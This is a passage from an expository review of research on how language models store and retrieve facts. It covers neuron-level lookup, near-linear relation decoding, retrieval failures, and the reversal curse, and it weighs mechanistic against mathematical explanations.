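- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's effect on one fact had almost no correlation with its effect on another.
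- The neurons that pass the sport to the readout should combine the two names themselves. Typically, only about 23% of the combined effect arose there, and the rest came from earlier neurons.

The other explanation was that the early layers turn each name into a unique scrambled code, whether or not the model knows the person, and the later layers look up that code. If so, the early vectors should contain no more information about the sport than the name tokens do. But a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the sport rose gradually from layer to layer. The layers did break up the additive structure of names, so the explanation may be partly right.

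The team also found a neuron that responded more to baseball players. Switching it off raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to unrelated text, such as the "External links" heading on Wikipedia.

The researchers think they mostly failed to explain the lookup, and suggest that it may not break down into simpler steps. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport does not help predict George Brett's, so training has no pattern to exploit and may produce any set of weights that gives the right answers, however disorganized. Small networks trained to memorize arbitrary labels were no easier to understand. These results support the general idea of explaining the reversal curse with a lookup table, but not Nanda's picture of a neuron that directly recognizes "Tom Cruise". They also show that the lack of a formula for the weights is only part of the difficulty, because the researchers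 had every weight and still couldn't describe what the layers did.

### Relations that are nearly linear

What happens after the lookup is sometimes much simpler. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) tried to replace the computation from a subject's vector s to the answer with an affine map,

Ms + b,

where the matrix M and the vector b are fixed for each relation. This is the vector version of a regression line, with a slope and an intercept. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the faithfulness of such a map as the share of subjects for which its top answer is correct.

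Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations tested. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J, the model under study, could name 69 of the executives. The computation is therefore close to linear for some relations and clearly nonlinear for others. Xia and Kalita (2025) report 90% faithfulness for relations between forms of words in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*.

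High faithfulness can be misleading. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that the score rises if the model and the map both keep giving the same default answer. Its own maps still scored 33 to 37 percentage points higher than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) found that how strongly the subject evokes the answer under a neutral prompt largely predicts which relations will be linear. A map for "capital of" may therefore work because "France" already evokes "Paris", in which case it reveals less about the relation itself.

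These maps are linear regression inside deep networks, but they don't make facts reversible. The map for "capital of" takes a country's vector after the early layers have added the country's attributes, and returns a vector close to the model's output. Even if we inverted the map mathematically, the network has no step that computes the inverse.

### Facts that a model knows but cannot retrieve

A model can have a fact stored in its weights and still score zero when tested on it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this with invented countries and capitals in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They first trained two copies of a small Pythia model on 1,000 facts, one using only statements such as "The capital of A is B", and the other using those statements plus four other forms, including "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer. They then trained both copies identically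 on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The table lists how often each copy gave the correct capital for the new facts.

| Request | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

None of the last four requests appeared in either stage of training. The first copy had learned the new facts but could hardly retrieve them when the request ended in a colon, and four times as much training on them did not help.

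To find the cause, the researchers ran the failing request "- Capital of X:" but replaced the early-layer vector in the last position before the answer with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%. Vectors from questions about another country's capital or about a currency worked almost as well, so the vector did not need to supply the fact itself.

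In the first layers, much of this effect is the same as that of changing the final colon to "is", which gave 94.8% without any intervention. Deeper in the network, that change doesn't fully explain the effect. By layer 6, a vector from "The weather today is" restored only about 2% of answers, while vectors from questions that named a country still restored at least 70%.

Jang and colleagues also trained the first copy on the same statements while shifting the vector before the answer towards the vectors that other forms of request produce. They tested the model without the shift on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate it. The model answered 94.3% correctly, compared with 2.4% after training without a shift and 10.0% after training with a random one. What a model can later do with a fact therefore depends partly on its internal state when it learns the fact.

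This study doesn't test reversed questions, since every request supplies the country and asks for the capital. But it shows that a failure that looks like ignorance can be a retrieval failure, and that one small intervention can reveal the difference. This makes it more plausible that models hold facts in both directions and merely fail to retrieve them in one, which is the view of Calderon and colleagues.

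The evidence also suggests that the two failures differ. Learning several request forms for one set of facts helped the model retrieve a separate set, but learning thirty of the invented-celebrity facts in both orders did not help models reverse the others. A request that ends in a colon still includes the subject, and therefore the key, while a reverse query leaves it out. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found signs of separate entries even in models that had learned both directions. Repeating the vector swap on reverse queries would be a good test of whether there is anything to retrieve.

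### The case for looking inside

Mechanistic accounts have a clear advantage over theorems about simplified models because they concern the network people want to understand. The theorems on bilinear models guarantee nothing at realistic sizes, whereas Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL itself. The advantage is smaller for the reversal curse than for factual recall in general, because the tracing studies concern forward recall.

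Mechanistic accounts also need no assumption about the distribution of the training data. A researcher can trace a fact through a downloaded model without knowing how often the fact appeared in pretraining, or in which order. The results still depend on some data, such as the prompts chosen for tracing and the text used to estimate C. For example, a finding that five layers look up sports may not apply to how a model recalls who composed a piece of music.

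A third reason to prefer mechanistic accounts is that interventions can refute them. Nanda and colleagues made definite predictions about the five layers they studied, tested them, and rejected their first explanation. Jang and colleagues compared their swaps with random vectors, and the random vectors had no effect. A toy model is harder to refute this way, because if a transformer behaves differently, one can always blame a simplifying assumption. But an intervention supports only the claim it tests. The editing results show that changing an answer through one layer does not establish that the layer normally produces the answer.

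### What the trained network leaves out

A description of the finished network doesn't explain how it got that way. Even if someone proved that a model had an entry from Tereshkova to "first woman in space" and none in the other direction, we would still want to know why gradient descent produced only one when the weights could have stored both. Nanda argues that the forward fact provides no gradient signal for the reverse entry. This is a claim about training, and Zhu and colleagues proved it for simple models.

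Kim and colleagues compared a network that could reverse facts with one that could not. This comparison has the same problem, because it shows how the two networks differ but not what in training produced the difference. Jang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by changing an internal state during learning and measuring the effect afterwards.

A mechanism found in one network may also be absent from another. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) found that in masked diffusion models, the first attention layer already mixes the wording of the relation into the vector of whichever entity is visible. The early MLP layers then look up the combination. When only the object is visible, the same process starts from the object, which a model that reads left to right cannot do in the same way. Left-to-right models also differ from one another. In Jang and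 colleagues' experiment, without the extra training, Qwen2.5 answered 60% of the "- Capital of X:" requests, while the smallest Pythia answered 0%. The editing formula applies more widely because it needs only a linear layer, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to a language model that is not a transformer.

Work on training has also produced more remedies than mechanistic work has. Nanda wrote that he could not think of a fix. When another commenter suggested training on reversed text, he agreed that it would work but thought it avoided the interesting question. Golovneva and colleagues later confirmed that it can work. Analyses of training led to other remedies, including the variable masking rate of Kitouni and colleagues and the identity bridge. Training on reversed text hardly required a theory, though, and mechanistic work has led to a remedy too.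 Guo and colleagues used their findings to design an editor that writes one value for each direction of a fact. It raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Like training on reversed text, the editor supplies the missing entry instead of teaching the model to infer it.

Nanda himself gave one of the more critical assessments of mechanistic work in a later review of *Fact Finding*. He called the results "fairly negative" and said they had moved him away from the ambition of fully reverse-engineering a network, though he still trusts the project's account of which layers do what. His team advises treating the lookup as a black box and studying how later layers use its output. That may be sensible for understanding models in general, but it would leave the reversal curse unexplained, because the missing reverse entry would be part of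 the lookup.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue for the mathematical approach, and they can point to a range of simplified networks that theorists have already solved. Such a theory can address questions that tracing one trained model cannot settle, such as what a different training set would have produced. It has done this only partly for the reversal curse. The analysis of a one-layer model correctly suggested that identity statements could help, but it did not predict which wording would work in a pretrained model.
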